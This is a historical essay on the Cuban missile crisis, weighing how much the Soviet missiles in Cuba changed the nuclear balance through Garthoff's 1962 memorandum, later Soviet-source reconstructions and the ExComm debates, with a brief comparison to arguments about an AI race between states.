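# The Cuban Missile Crisis as a Confrontation over a Sudden Shift in the Strategic Balance

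## The two nuclear arsenals and the thirteen days of October 1962

The Cuban missile crisis was a confrontation between the United States and the Soviet Union in October 1962 over nuclear missiles that the Soviet Union was secretly installing in Cuba. An American U-2 spy plane photographed the launch sites on 14 October, and President John F. Kennedy learned of them two days later. He announced a naval blockade of the island, which he called a quarantine, and prepared for an air strike and an invasion. On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that he would return the missiles to the Soviet Union. Historians commonly regard the crisis as the closest the Cold War came to nuclear war.

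Some of Kennedy's advisers thought the Soviet missiles in Cuba would shift the nuclear balance between the two countries, and others thought they would change it very little. Judging who was right requires some knowledge of what each side's weapons could reach and what each government believed about the other's forces in the years before the crisis.

Kennedy took office in January 1961. Khrushchev headed both the Soviet government and the Communist Party, and the plan to put missiles in Cuba was his. *The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962* (Miro, 1993), a Library of Congress study for the American Joint Staff, dates the idea to April 1962. Fidel Castro, Cuba's prime minister, came to power in the revolution of 1959 and defeated an American-backed invasion at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. His government agreed to the deployment at the end of May 1962, on the understanding that the missiles would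 stay under Soviet control.

Kennedy took advice from an improvised group of officials, the Executive Committee of the National Security Council, or ExComm. Its members included Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara, Secretary of State Dean Rusk and Attorney General Robert Kennedy, the president's brother. Because the president secretly taped the meetings, much of the argument survives word for word. Miro judges the ExComm a central actor in the first week of the crisis but less pivotal in the second.

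### Missiles, bombers and range

The United States and the Soviet Union could deliver nuclear weapons by bomber or missile. Bombers take hours to arrive and air defences can shoot them down, but commanders can call them back. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Ingredients of Effective Deterrence* lists the American bombers in service during the crisis, the large B-52 and the smaller B-47, and the tankers that refuelled them in the air. A ballistic missile burns its fuel in the first minutes of flight, then its warhead coasts and falls onto the target. In 1962 no country had a working defence against ballistic missiles or could recall one after launch.

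Missiles are classed by range. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) flies more than about 5,500 kilometres, enough to reach the United States from Soviet territory. The Soviet medium-range missiles (MRBMs) came in two versions, with ranges of 700 and 1,100 nautical miles (about 1,300 and 2,000 kilometres). An intermediate-range missile (IRBM) with a range of 2,000 nautical miles (about 3,700 kilometres) was on its way. The United States had intermediate-range missiles, called Jupiters, in Italy and Turkey. According to Miro, the Soviet defence minister told Khrushchev that the Jupiters in Turkey could strike the Soviet Union within ten minutes, while missiles fired from Soviet soil would need twenty-five to reach America.

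Most of the Soviet missile force could not reach America at all. American intelligence agencies took stock of it in September 1961, in an estimate available as the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*. They credited the Soviet Union with 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles. Most of these stood in the western Soviet Union, within range of NATO countries in Europe, and the rest faced the Middle East and the Far East. For missiles that could hit the United States the agencies counted 10 to 25 launchers. (They counted launchers because a launcher that survived could fire again after some hours.)

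Cuba was valuable to Moscow because it lies about 150 kilometres from Florida. A missile with a range of 1,100 nautical miles could not reach the United States from Ukraine, but it could hit Washington from western Cuba. One with a range of 2,000 nautical miles could hit most of the continental United States from there. By shipping missiles of a kind it already built in quantity, the Soviet Union could threaten targets that otherwise required ICBMs, of which it had very few.

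The strategic balance compares what each side's long-range forces could do to the other, whether striking first or striking back, so it depends on more than the number of missiles. A first strike is a surprise nuclear attack meant to destroy the other side's nuclear forces before they can be used. The victim's retaliatory force is whatever survives that attack and can still reach its targets. Suppose two countries have a hundred missiles each, but one keeps them on open launch pads at known locations and the other hides them in submarines. The missiles on launch pads might be destroyed in the first hour of a war, so the balance strongly favors the country with submarines even though the totals are equal.

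Retaliation matters because it sets the price of striking first, and so supports deterrence: the use of a threat to stop an opponent from doing something it has not yet done. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on AI competition that uses the Cold War standoff as its contrast case, condenses the logic into one formula. Let π be the probability that a first strike destroys the rival's arsenal before it can retaliate, D the damage the attacker suffers if it does not, and I a cost the attacker pays either way. Striking is worthwhile only if the prize is bigger than

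V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

If, for example, I is zero and D is 100, a prize worth about 11 justifies an attack with a 90 per cent chance of success, but an attack with a 10 per cent chance requires a prize worth 900. A government that wants to be safe from attack therefore tries to push π towards zero by hiding its weapons, hardening them or keeping them on the move. Here π is the probability of complete success, so a strike that left a handful of missiles able to fire would count as a failure in this model, however many it destroyed.

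### The missile gap

In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. On 26 August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful ICBM test, and on 4 October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American politicians and journalists began to speak of a "missile gap", meaning that the Soviet Union would have ICBMs sooner and in greater numbers than the United States.

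Kennedy, then a senator, was one of them. In *Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy, in the Senate, August 14, 1958*, he expected the most critical years to be 1960 to 1964. He worried that the United States was unwilling and unable to strike first, and so would have to rely on its forces after a Soviet attack. He did not claim that the country would lose the means to devastate the Soviet Union.

The missile gap did not exist. Bird and Bird explain how the belief in it took hold in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a collection of studies and documents released by the CIA. Soviet secrecy left Western intelligence with almost no sources inside the missile programme, and Khrushchev boasted about its progress. In February 1959 he claimed that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs. American agencies had to guess, and they tended to guess in line with their own interests. In 1960 the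 US Air Force, which stood to gain the most from a large Soviet threat, predicted about 200 Soviet ICBMs by the middle of 1961. The Army and Navy predicted about 50, which was still too high, and the CIA chose a figure in between.

The remedy was photography from space. U-2 flights had found the Soviet test ranges but had covered too little of the country to show whether and where missiles were deployed. Ruling out a large force was harder than proving that a single site existed, because it meant looking everywhere missiles might be. In August 1960 the first fully successful satellite of the CIA's Corona programme brought back more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. Over the following year analysts went through the suspected sites and found that many had nothing to do with ICBMs or were barely under construction. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovskiy, a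 Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing and had very few working ICBMs.

This was the evidence behind the September 1961 estimate of 10 to 25 launchers. The agencies cautioned that they had good coverage of only a little more than half of the territory where ICBMs were most likely to be. They thought there were so few launchers because Moscow had chosen to build only a small number of its cumbersome first-generation missiles while it developed a better one, which they expected in the second half of 1962. They forecast 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963. The Air Force's intelligence chief dissented, as he believed that about 50 were already in service and forecast 250 by mid-1963.

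Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, made the new picture public on 21 October 1961 in a speech to business leaders at Hot Springs, Virginia. Time magazine, which printed long excerpts, reported that Kennedy and the State Department had approved the text. Gilpatric said that after a Soviet surprise attack, the United States could still deliver at least as much destruction as the Soviet Union could deliver by striking first with its whole force. He called this retaliatory force a "second-strike capability" and contrasted Khrushchev's threats of rocket attack with what he called American nuclear superiority. The excerpts do not include the number of Soviet missiles.

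In a 1986 interview held by the American Archive of Public Broadcasting, Gilpatric said the speech had two purposes, one connected with the dispute over Western access to Berlin and the other with discussions inside NATO. He also told the Boston broadcaster WGBH that he and McNamara had realised by February or March 1961 that the gap ran in America's favour. If so, they were well ahead of the intelligence agencies, which still credited Moscow with a larger force in June and cut their official estimate only in September. Gilpatric may, however, have made the story neater in retrospect. Either way, a year before the crisis both governments knew that the United States was ahead, and Khrushchev knew that the Americans were aware of their lead.

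### From the U-2 flight to the end of the quarantine

Soviet ships began carrying the missiles to Cuba on 8 September 1962, by Miro's chronology. The main events then ran as follows.

- 14 October: A U-2 photographed missile sites under construction in Cuba.
- 16 October: Kennedy received the news and called together the advisers who became the ExComm.
- 21 October: The ExComm had narrowed the choice to an air strike or a naval quarantine.
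- 22 October: Kennedy revealed the missiles on television and announced the quarantine.
- 23 October: The Organization of American States voted unanimously to call for the missiles' removal.
- 24 October: The quarantine took effect, and Soviet ships carrying weapons stopped or turned back.
- 24 October: American strategic bomber and missile forces went to DEFCON 2, one step below readiness for nuclear war.
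- 25 October: The American ambassador, Adlai Stevenson, showed the U-2 photographs to the UN Security Council.
- 26 October: Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy suggesting terms for removing the missiles.
- 27 October: A second letter from Khrushchev added the Jupiter missiles in Turkey to his terms.
- 27 October: A Soviet air-defence unit shot down a U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot.
- 27 October: Robert Kennedy met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, in the evening.
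- 28 October: Khrushchev announced over Radio Moscow that he would withdraw the missiles.
- 20 November: Kennedy lifted the quarantine.

Sources differ on the date of Khrushchev's first offer. Miro puts it on 27 October, while the US National Archives' Prologue Magazine and a Dickinson College timeline both date the letter to 26 October.

### The comparison with an AI race

Writers on artificial intelligence have lately returned to the crisis because some of them expect AI to shift power suddenly between rival states. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals, and decisive AI is an AI system or programme that would give the state controlling it such a lead. The interviewer Luisa Rodriguez explains that some theorists think sophisticated AI could do this by locating and destroying all of an adversary's nuclear weapons, including retaliatory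 forces of the kind Gilpatric was describing. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, compare this prospect directly with Cuba. They find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless, yet they think either might risk nuclear war, as Kennedy did, before accepting that the other would gain a decisive strategic advantage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) also borrows from the Cold War, likening the threat to sabotage a rival's AI project to nuclear deterrence. These arguments depend on whether AI could produce so large a lead, which specialists dispute. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects papers on whether AI that matched people across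 most mental work would alter the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive capabilities into more hands. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that nuclear states could protect their forces with countermeasures that even a superhuman AI would struggle to defeat.

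## What the missiles in Cuba added to Soviet nuclear strength

Kennedy's government implied in his 22 October speech and other official statements that the Soviet missiles were overturning the nuclear balance, according to the Arms Control Association's *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later*. *Radical Responses to Radical Regimes* (1995), a National Defense University paper, similarly claims that the missiles would have added greatly to limited Soviet firepower and threatened to alter the balance dramatically.

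How much the missiles in Cuba added to Soviet nuclear strength depends on what one counts. One could count all the nuclear weapons each country owned, the weapons the Soviet Union could land on the United States in its first salvo, or the American weapons that would survive a Soviet attack and could be used to retaliate. The missiles did not change the total number of weapons, but they greatly increased the first salvo. Their effect on American retaliation can look large or small depending on how one expresses it.

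Robert Norris, a nuclear weapons analyst who reconstructed both sides' forces, puts the American stockpile in October 1962 at about 26,400 warheads and the Soviet one at about 3,300, a ratio of eight to one (*The Cuban Missile Crisis*, 2012). The Arms Control Association gives figures of 27,000 and 3,000. Shipping warheads to Cuba did not change these totals, because Moscow was moving weapons it already owned.

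Most of the American warheads were for battlefield use, as Kristensen and Norris, in *Cuban Missile Crisis*, point out. At full readiness the United States could have sent about 3,500 weapons against the Soviet Union, by Norris's count. The Soviet Union had 300 to 320 that could reach the United States, about 40 of them on missiles and the rest on bombers. (Kristensen and Norris's joint summary allows for as many as 500.)

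### Garthoff's estimate of 27 October

On 27 October 1962, Raymond Garthoff of the State Department's Office of Politico-Military Affairs prepared a two-page, top-secret memorandum for the ExComm, *The Military Significance of the Soviet Missile Bases in Cuba*. Norris considers it one of the more authoritative records of what American intelligence believed at the time.

Garthoff counted 24 MRBM launchers in Cuba and thought 20 of them were fully operational. He expected 12 IRBM launchers to be ready by mid-December, and another four later unless the quarantine had already stopped them. He compared these with an estimated 75 ICBM launchers in the Soviet Union and concluded that the missiles in Cuba would enlarge the first salvo by over 40 per cent. His figure must include IRBMs that were not yet ready, because the 24 MRBM launchers alone would add only 32 per cent. With 12 IRBM launchers the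 increase is 48 per cent, and with 16 it is 53 per cent. Each launcher had a second missile, but crews would have needed four to six hours to fire it, too late for the first salvo.

He also estimated how many American weapons would survive a Soviet attack without warning at the end of 1962. The completed bases in Cuba, he wrote, would reduce the number of survivors by about 30 per cent and leave about 15 per cent of the pre-attack force. He did not give the figure without Cuba, but simple arithmetic supplies it. If the 30 per cent is a share of the weapons that would otherwise have survived, then

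survivors without Cuba × 0.7 = 15 per cent, so survivors without Cuba ≈ 21 per cent.

If he meant 30 percentage points, the figure without Cuba would be 45 per cent. But he wrote that the number of surviving weapons would fall by 30 per cent, which fits the first reading better.

On that reading, a Soviet surprise attack would have destroyed about 79 per cent of the American force without the missiles in Cuba and 85 per cent with them. The missiles would therefore have destroyed a further 6 per cent of the whole force, or nearly a third of what would otherwise have survived. Portland State University's *U.S.-USSR Strategic Forces, 1962*, a course page that cites Garthoff and McNamara, lists among the deployment's effects a theoretical ability to destroy 80 to 85 per cent of American strategic weapons. If the arithmetic above is right, most of that ability would have existed without the missiles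 in Cuba.

Garthoff did not state the size of the force his percentages refer to. Norris reports that Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American bombers and ICBMs, had 1,422 weapons ready on 19 October, before the alert. As a rough guide, 21 per cent of that total is about 300 weapons and 15 per cent is about 210.

### Why bombers were exposed to missiles from Cuba

Bombers carried most of the American weapons, and a bomber is an easy target until it takes off. According to Garthoff, the Soviet Union had too few ICBMs to cover all the SAC bases and the ICBM sites that lacked blast protection. Missiles in Cuba would fill this gap by putting another 26 American ICBMs and over 100 B-47 bombers within reach. About 40 per cent of the bomber force was based within range of the MRBMs, and almost all of it within range of the IRBMs, partly because SAC had concentrated its bases in the South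 and Midwest.

Bombers can escape if their crews have warning, but the United States had no early-warning radar on its southern approaches. A missile from Cuba would have reached Washington in about 13 minutes. Norris reports that under the American war plan of 1961, the United States could launch 1,685 weapons with 15 minutes' warning and 3,267 with 14 hours or more.

Garthoff also rated the missiles in Cuba highly, putting their reliability at 80 per cent and expecting half the warheads to land within 1 to 1.5 nautical miles (about 2 to 3 kilometres) of the target. The MRBMs had a yield of up to 3 megatons and the IRBMs up to 5, a megaton being the explosive force of a million tons of TNT. An explosion of that size wrecks parked aircraft even when the warhead misses by a couple of kilometres, but a missile in an underground concrete silo is much harder to destroy.

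He cautioned that the surviving American weapons could still cause considerable destruction and that the Soviets could not rely on as much surprise as his calculation assumed. He also thought the change was very unlikely to tempt them into war. Even so, he called the effect "a serious dilution of US strategic deterrent capability".

His doubt about surprise was well founded. A missile from Soviet territory needed about half an hour to reach the United States. If all the missiles left together, the warheads from Cuba would explode about 17 minutes before the others and alert every base they had not hit. To make the warheads land together, Soviet commanders would have to launch the ICBMs first, and the American radar in Greenland might detect them. The time needed to prepare the ICBMs also made surprise difficult. Norris notes that the oldest took twenty hours to make ready, and the newer ones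 on open pads took three.

Garthoff's strongest claim was that, unless an effective quarantine prevented it, the Soviet Union could add enough launchers in Cuba "to threaten the entire strategic balance of power". It had over 500 MRBMs and IRBMs at home, and they cost less than ICBMs.

### What had actually reached Cuba

Garthoff worked from aerial photographs and intelligence estimates, but Norris had Soviet sources that became available decades later, and they change both halves of the salvo calculation. The Soviet Union had 42 ICBMs, according to Sergei Karlov, a historian of its missile forces, so the American estimate of 75 was nearly twice the real number.

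The Soviet Union had delivered 24 MRBM launchers to Cuba, with 36 combat missiles, six training missiles and 36 one-megaton warheads. The IRBMs and their launchers never arrived because Moscow ordered the ships carrying them to turn back. A cargo ship brought 24 IRBM warheads to the port of La Isabela on 23 October, hours before the quarantine began, but the crew never unloaded them. The Soviets had originally planned to deploy 24 MRBM and 16 IRBM launchers, which matches Garthoff's upper estimate.

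Fewer of the launchers were ready than he believed. Igor Statsenko, the Soviet general in charge of the missile troops in Cuba, said only six to eight were operational when the order to dismantle them came on 28 October. The table shows how much each possible number of launchers in Cuba adds to the first missile salvo, in percentages calculated from the launcher counts.

| Launchers in Cuba | Number | Increase over 75 ICBMs (Garthoff) | Increase over 42 ICBMs (Norris) |
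|---|---|---|---|
| Operational on 28 October | 6–8 | 8–11% | 14–19% |
| All MRBM launchers | 24 | 32% | 57% |
| MRBMs and 12 IRBMs | 36 | 48% | 86% |
| Full Soviet plan | 40 | 53% | 95% |

American intelligence overestimated how many launchers were ready in Cuba, which exaggerated the threat. But it also overestimated the number of Soviet ICBMs, which made Cuba's relative contribution look smaller than it was. If Moscow had completed its plan, it would have almost doubled the number of missiles it could fire at the United States in a first salvo. Portland State University also describes the effect as a doubling of the Soviet missile force.

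These percentages leave out bombers. The Soviet Union had about 160 that could reach the United States, carrying some 270 weapons. Adding 24 missiles to the whole Soviet force of 300 to 320 weapons is an increase of only about 8 per cent. But Norris thinks that American and Canadian air defences, which included nuclear-armed fighters, would probably have stopped every bomber. If he is right, ICBMs made up nearly all of the Soviet threat, and the missiles in Cuba were a very large addition. If a third of the bomber weapons had got through, the addition would have been about 18 per cent. Missile submarines hardly change these figures, because Soviet boats had to come within a few hundred miles of their targets and, by Norris's account, none played a part in the crisis.

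Norris does not give enough detail to redo the estimate of surviving American weapons, but his findings suggest that Garthoff's estimate was too low. The 30 per cent reduction was a forecast for a complex that the Soviets never finished. Without the IRBMs, the missiles in Cuba could reach 38 per cent of the bases for the large B-52 bombers and 8 per cent of those for Atlas, the most numerous American ICBM. Their warheads had a third of the yield that Garthoff allowed for. And if the Soviet Union had many fewer ICBMs than he supposed, more American weapons would have survived an attack, whether or not there were missiles in Cuba.

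The Soviets had delivered 158 nuclear warheads to Cuba by the time the quarantine began, but only 36 were for missiles then on the island that could reach deep into the United States. Another 80 were for cruise missiles with a range of 50 to 60 miles, and 12 were for rockets with a range of 20 to 25 miles. Six were bombs for light aircraft that could reach southern Florida, and the rest were for intermediate-range missiles (IRBMs) that had not arrived. American officials did not know about the short-range nuclear weapons, and McNamara did not believe that the warheads for the Soviet missiles had arrived. The short-range weapons could have killed thousands of American soldiers in an invasion, but they had almost no effect on the strategic balance.

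### Whether a few surviving weapons were enough

Even 15 per cent of the American force was a terrible threat. The 1961 war plan included targets in more than 150 Soviet and allied urban areas, and some 210 surviving weapons could have struck a large share of them, even after failures and losses to air defences. If two or three hundred weapons survived, the chance of complete success (π in the first-strike formula) was practically zero with or without the missiles in Cuba, and no realistic gain would have justified the attack.

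According to Walter Poole's official history of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2011), McNamara made a similar calculation about surviving Soviet missiles on 5 November 1962, a week after Khrushchev backed down. Looking ahead to 1968, he estimated that an American attack might, in very favourable circumstances, reduce the Soviet force to 100 ICBMs and 100 submarine missiles, which could still cause 150 million casualties. General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, believed that losing much more than 10 per cent of its population would destroy a nation's will to resist, so even fewer casualties would be enough for deterrence.

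Part of the American force was also out of reach of the missiles in Cuba. In normal times, three submarines were on alert with 48 Polaris missiles. They could fire these while submerged, and a Soviet attack on airfields would not have damaged them. After Kennedy's speech, seven submarines were on alert with 112 missiles. SAC raised its flights of armed B-52s from 12 a day to 66, with each bomber generally carrying two to four bombs. It also dispersed 183 B-47s to 32 airfields. It had 2,952 weapons ready by 4 November, about twice as many as before the alert, according to Norris. By the time Garthoff wrote his memorandum, the Soviet Union had lost the chance to make the kind of surprise attack his calculation assumed.

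This is a convincing reply to the fear that the missiles in Cuba would tempt Khrushchev to attack, but it is less convincing if the American force had other purposes. The 1961 plan classed 800 of its aiming points as military targets, and 210 weapons could not have covered them. Early in 1962 General Lyman Lemnitzer, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told McNamara that nuclear superiority meant being able to disarm the enemy's nuclear forces whatever the enemy did, end the war on favourable terms and survive as a viable nation. By that standard the missiles in Cuba weakened the American position, because they reduced the number of American weapons that would survive a Soviet attack and increased the number of Soviet weapons that the United States would need to destroy.

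The Joint Chiefs of Staff defended this view in their reply to McNamara's November proposals. They did not expect the United States to escape serious damage in a nuclear war, but they wanted a first strike powerful enough to leave it stronger than its enemies. Otherwise, they argued, NATO allies would not believe that America would use nuclear weapons to save Western Europe. McNamara thought that a full first-strike capability was extremely expensive and almost certainly unattainable. Two people could therefore accept all of Garthoff's figures and still disagree about whether the balance had shifted in any way that mattered. (Whether American superiority influenced the outcome of the crisis is a separate dispute.)

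### Whether the gain would have lasted

On 27 October, the date of Garthoff's memorandum, the first two Minuteman missiles went on alert in Montana. Minuteman burned solid fuel, so crews could keep it ready to fire, and it sat in a hardened silo. The MRBMs in Cuba could not reach Montana. The IRBMs could have, but their limited accuracy would have made them much less effective against silos than against airfields.

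In October 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff told Kennedy that the United States had 42 ICBMs and would have 382 two years later, compared with a forecast of 75 to 125 for the Soviet Union. Even if all 40 launchers planned for Cuba were added to the higher Soviet forecast, the American lead in 1963 would have been more than two to one.

During the crisis the United States had at most 182 ICBMs and 112 Polaris missiles on alert. By the end of 1964 it had 931 ICBMs and 336 Polaris missiles. The increase of about 970 averaged roughly 37 missiles a month, nearly as many as the number of launchers in the entire Soviet plan for Cuba. The new missiles were also in silos and submarines. The weakness Garthoff described belonged to the few years when American retaliation depended mainly on bombers parked at open bases, and that period was ending by 1964.

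The Soviet Union might have kept adding missiles in Cuba, as Garthoff warned. It had 528 MRBMs in 1962, and shipping another hundred to Cuba would have been cheaper than building a hundred ICBMs. But Norris's reconstruction includes no such plan. Soviet planners had intended to base seven missile submarines in Cuba, with 21 missiles between them, but dropped the idea before the crisis. In October 1962, however, American officials could not have known that 40 launchers was the limit.

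The Soviet Union eventually closed the gap with missiles based at home. American intelligence estimates put its ICBM force in mid-1969 at 400 to 800, which Poole calls a serious underestimate. Ruscoe (2019), in *Prying the Bond that Ties*, dates the waning of American nuclear dominance to the late 1960s. At the size Moscow planned, then, the force in Cuba would probably have improved the Soviet Union's 1962 position substantially for two or three years. To prolong that improvement, Khrushchev would have had to keep sending missiles after the Americans had discovered the first ones.

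## Why Kennedy and his advisers called the missiles intolerable

Kennedy decided that the missiles must be removed before his advisers had debated how much they changed the nuclear balance. On 16 October, eleven days before Garthoff wrote his memorandum, Kennedy was already planning to destroy them. Towards the end of the first White House meeting on the missiles, he said, "We're certainly going to do number one," according to the transcript published by the JFK Library, meaning an air strike on the launch sites. His advisers disagreed about the missiles' strategic effect when they discussed it that evening.

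### The exchange on the evening of 16 October

McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, asked, "How gravely does this change the strategic balance?", according to Naftali and Zelikow's transcript, *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*. McNamara replied that he had asked the Joint Chiefs much the same thing that afternoon, and that they had said "Substantially". He added, "My own personal view is: Not at all." Bundy's guess was "Not so much." JFK Library's *Off the Record Meeting on Cuba*, an older transcript of the same tape, has the same words for all these quotations.

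The two versions differ a moment later over whether Bundy said the missiles did not "improve" anything in the strategic balance or did not "prove" anything. The tape is hard to hear, and in *Cuban Missile Crisis Meetings* the JFK Library advises readers to check every quotation against the recording.

General Marshall Carter, the deputy director of the CIA, then mistakenly told Kennedy that the intelligence estimators had also seen no strategic gain for Moscow. As Naftali and Zelikow point out, the estimate of 19 September had found that the Soviet Union could derive "considerable military advantage" from such missiles. The estimators had doubted only that Khrushchev would take the risk. Carter's error made McNamara's opinion sound better supported that evening than it was.

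Taylor conceded part of McNamara's point, saying that, viewed coldly, these were "just a few more missiles targeted on the United States". But he warned that they could become an important reinforcement of the Soviet striking force, and that "We have no idea how far they will go." He added that missiles in Cuba would mean much more to Americans than missiles in the Soviet Union. When Kennedy asked why Khrushchev would bother if the gain was so small, even Bundy was less dismissive. He supposed that Soviet generals had been urging Khrushchev for a year and a half to seize "a golden opportunity to add to his strategic capability".

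Kennedy thought aloud about what would happen once the missiles had warheads. Attacking them would be too much of a gamble, and the Soviets would build up air bases, bring in "more and more", and then put pressure on Berlin. He continued that "you may say" it made no difference whether the missile that blew you up came from the Soviet Union or from 90 miles away: "Geography doesn't mean that much." Kennedy seems to have only half accepted this argument, though the remark alone sounds like agreement with McNamara. He introduced it with "you may say", and he had just described several ways the missiles would make a difference.

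A few minutes later, Kennedy said he should have told the Soviets in September that the United States did not care about such missiles, instead of saying he would not allow them. But he had given the warning, and he said that if the Soviets went ahead anyway and "we do nothing, then I would think that our risks increase". He now sided with McNamara on the military question, since the Soviets had "enough to blow us up now anyway". He called the confrontation "a political struggle as much as military".

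### What the Chiefs and Paul Nitze feared

McNamara is the source for the Chiefs' answer, "Substantially". The Office of the Historian's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meeting, October 16* cover the afternoon session he attended but do not include the exchange. The notes are selective and were made in 1976 from fuller transcripts that have apparently not survived, so the omission is little evidence against his account.

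The notes record what worried the Chiefs that day. General Seth McKee of the Air Force said that once the missiles were operational, Castro could threaten retaliation for any American move against him. General David Shoup, the commandant of the Marine Corps, thought Moscow might be trying to threaten the United States without exposing Soviet territory to retaliation. Neither described the surprise attack on American bombers that Garthoff later calculated. According to Naftali and Zelikow, the Chiefs presumed that the Soviets would not start a nuclear war. They feared instead that the missiles would shield Cuba and limit what the United States could do in its own region. Bundy made a similar point that evening, saying that if the deployment went on, "an attack on Cuba becomes general war".

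The Chiefs recommended a surprise attack on the missiles, airfields, air defences and other military targets, with preparations for an invasion. They were willing to attack even after the missiles became operational. But they would rather have done nothing than strike only the missiles, because the surviving aircraft could then have hit American territory. Admiral George Anderson, the chief of naval operations, wanted an invasion to remove the communist government, although he did not regard a communist Cuba without missiles as a military threat. Taylor, however, doubted that an invasion was necessary.

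Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defense who sat with the ExComm, had a broader reason for caring about the balance. *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of him, quotes an August 1962 report that drew on the work of a group he led. The report argued that Soviet leaders had been cautious while they knew that their nuclear capability "existed mainly in their opponents' minds". Now that the capability was real and growing, the report said, they might judge risks differently, though they probably would not abandon caution altogether. On this reasoning, the missiles in Cuba could do harm by making Khrushchev bolder, even if they never made a first strike attractive.

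Nitze was also confident that the Soviets would not escalate against superior American forces. These two beliefs are in some tension, because 40 launchers in Cuba could hardly have cancelled an American lead large enough to make Khrushchev back down. Nitze could reply that such a lead had to be defended while it lasted. In June he had objected when McNamara cut a draft policy paper's passage on how far American forces could worsen the communist bloc's position in a nuclear war. Like the Joint Chiefs, he wanted to preserve American superiority as well as the ability to retaliate.

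### The September warnings

Suppose McNamara was right and the missiles left the balance unchanged. Kennedy's government still had a case for refusing to accept them, which can be pieced together from the tapes and from his later remarks:

- Kennedy had warned publicly that he would act if the Soviet Union put offensive missiles in Cuba.
- The Soviet government did so anyway, in secret, while denying it.
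- If he let the missiles stay, allies and opponents would doubt other American promises.
- The missiles would look like a gain in Soviet power, and governments would respond to the appearance.
- The American public would not accept a president who did nothing.

Much of this concerns credibility, meaning other people's belief that a government will do what it has threatened or promised.

Kennedy's warnings were public but imprecise. On 4 September the White House said that "the gravest issues would arise" if evidence of Soviet missiles appeared, and Kennedy was blunter at a press conference on 13 September, according to the *Introduction to The Presidential Recordings of John F. Kennedy, Volume 4*. On 16 October, McNamara told his colleagues that the administration had committed to act if Cuba acquired the capacity for offensive action against the United States. "We said we'd act," he said.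 "Well, how will we act?" The pledge ruled out doing nothing without requiring an air strike.

The warnings may also have come too late. Bundy reminded Kennedy that the Soviets had probably made their decision before he issued them. Douglas Dillon, the treasury secretary, answered that they had not changed it afterwards. Both points have some force, because the plan dated from the spring but the first missiles left for Cuba four days after the first warning. Khrushchev still had time to stop, although he would have had to abandon a large operation already under way.

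Kennedy presumably would have had reasons to want the missiles kept out even if he had never issued a warning. His wish that he had told the world "we don't care" suggests that he felt trapped by his pledge. He had not expected to have to honour it because, as he admitted, few of his advisers had thought Khrushchev would send such missiles. But later that evening he wondered whether the real mistake had been failing to warn the Soviets before the summer, which suggests that he wanted to prevent the deployment and not just to keep his word. His fears about Berlin and about further deployments also did not depend on anything he had said in September.

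Kennedy would probably have opposed the missiles even without the warning, but the warning made it harder to play them down and gave him less freedom over how and how soon to respond. He explained his general view of such commitments that December in American Presidency Project's *Television and Radio Interview* (1962), while discussing his fight with the steel companies over prices: "There is no sense in raising hell, and then not being successful."

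### Soviet secrecy and the American missiles in Turkey

The Soviet deception is well documented. On 11 September the Soviet news agency TASS announced that Soviet rockets were so powerful that Moscow did not need to look for launch sites abroad. Ambassador Dobrynin gave Robert Kennedy a similar assurance, perhaps without knowing the truth. On 16 October Khrushchev told the American ambassador in Moscow that he would do nothing to make relations more difficult before his planned visit to the United Nations in November. Two days later, Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko told Kennedy at the White House that there were no offensive missiles in Cuba. Kennedy, concealing what he knew, read him the September warning, and Gromyko did not respond.

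According to History News Network's account of the morning of 16 October, Kennedy was angry about the secrecy from the start. The secrecy was also evidence about Soviet intentions, because a government that expected no objection would have had less reason to hide the missiles. In the December interview, Kennedy said it would be some time before the two governments could reach any real understanding.

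His advisers also saw an advantage in the Soviet deception. Gilpatric observed on 16 October that the president's position would be stronger if the Soviets had lied to him. Alexis Johnson, a senior State Department official, suggested prompting them to deny the missiles again, this time in public at the United Nations. The lies helped Kennedy persuade other people, but they did not make the missiles more dangerous. The launchers would have threatened the same American airfields even if Khrushchev had announced the deployment as a treaty between two sovereign states.

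An open deployment would also have been harder to distinguish from what the United States had done in Turkey. Kennedy inadvertently made the comparison in a taped meeting, saying the Soviet move was as if the United States suddenly put a large number of medium-range missiles in Turkey, which would be "goddamn dangerous". Bundy replied, "Well, we did, Mr. President." Kennedy objected that this had been five years ago. He was right about the offer, which the United States had made to its allies in late 1957, but the Jupiters did not reach Turkey until 1961–62. That same morning, he had asked how many missiles were there, and an adviser had said there were about fifteen.

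The American argument that no great power could be expected to live with a rival's nuclear missiles close to its border fails because the Soviet Union was living with the American Jupiters. Rusk even passed on a theory of the CIA director, John McCone, that Khrushchev wanted Americans to learn how that felt. Kennedy could still consistently object that Khrushchev had lied and had ignored an explicit warning, since Washington had offered its own missiles publicly, but he could not so easily claim that the Soviet missiles were illegitimate in themselves.

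### What allies and opponents would conclude

Kennedy's advisers had reason to doubt that European allies would lose faith in him if he tolerated the missiles. The allies already lived within range of Soviet medium-range missiles, and Bundy expected them to ask why Americans could not do the same. He also thought the West Germans would accuse Washington of endangering Berlin over Cuba. Rusk feared that attacking without consulting the allies might leave the United States isolated and the alliance "crumbling", as it had been for a time during the Suez crisis of 1956, when Britain and France attacked Egypt against American wishes.

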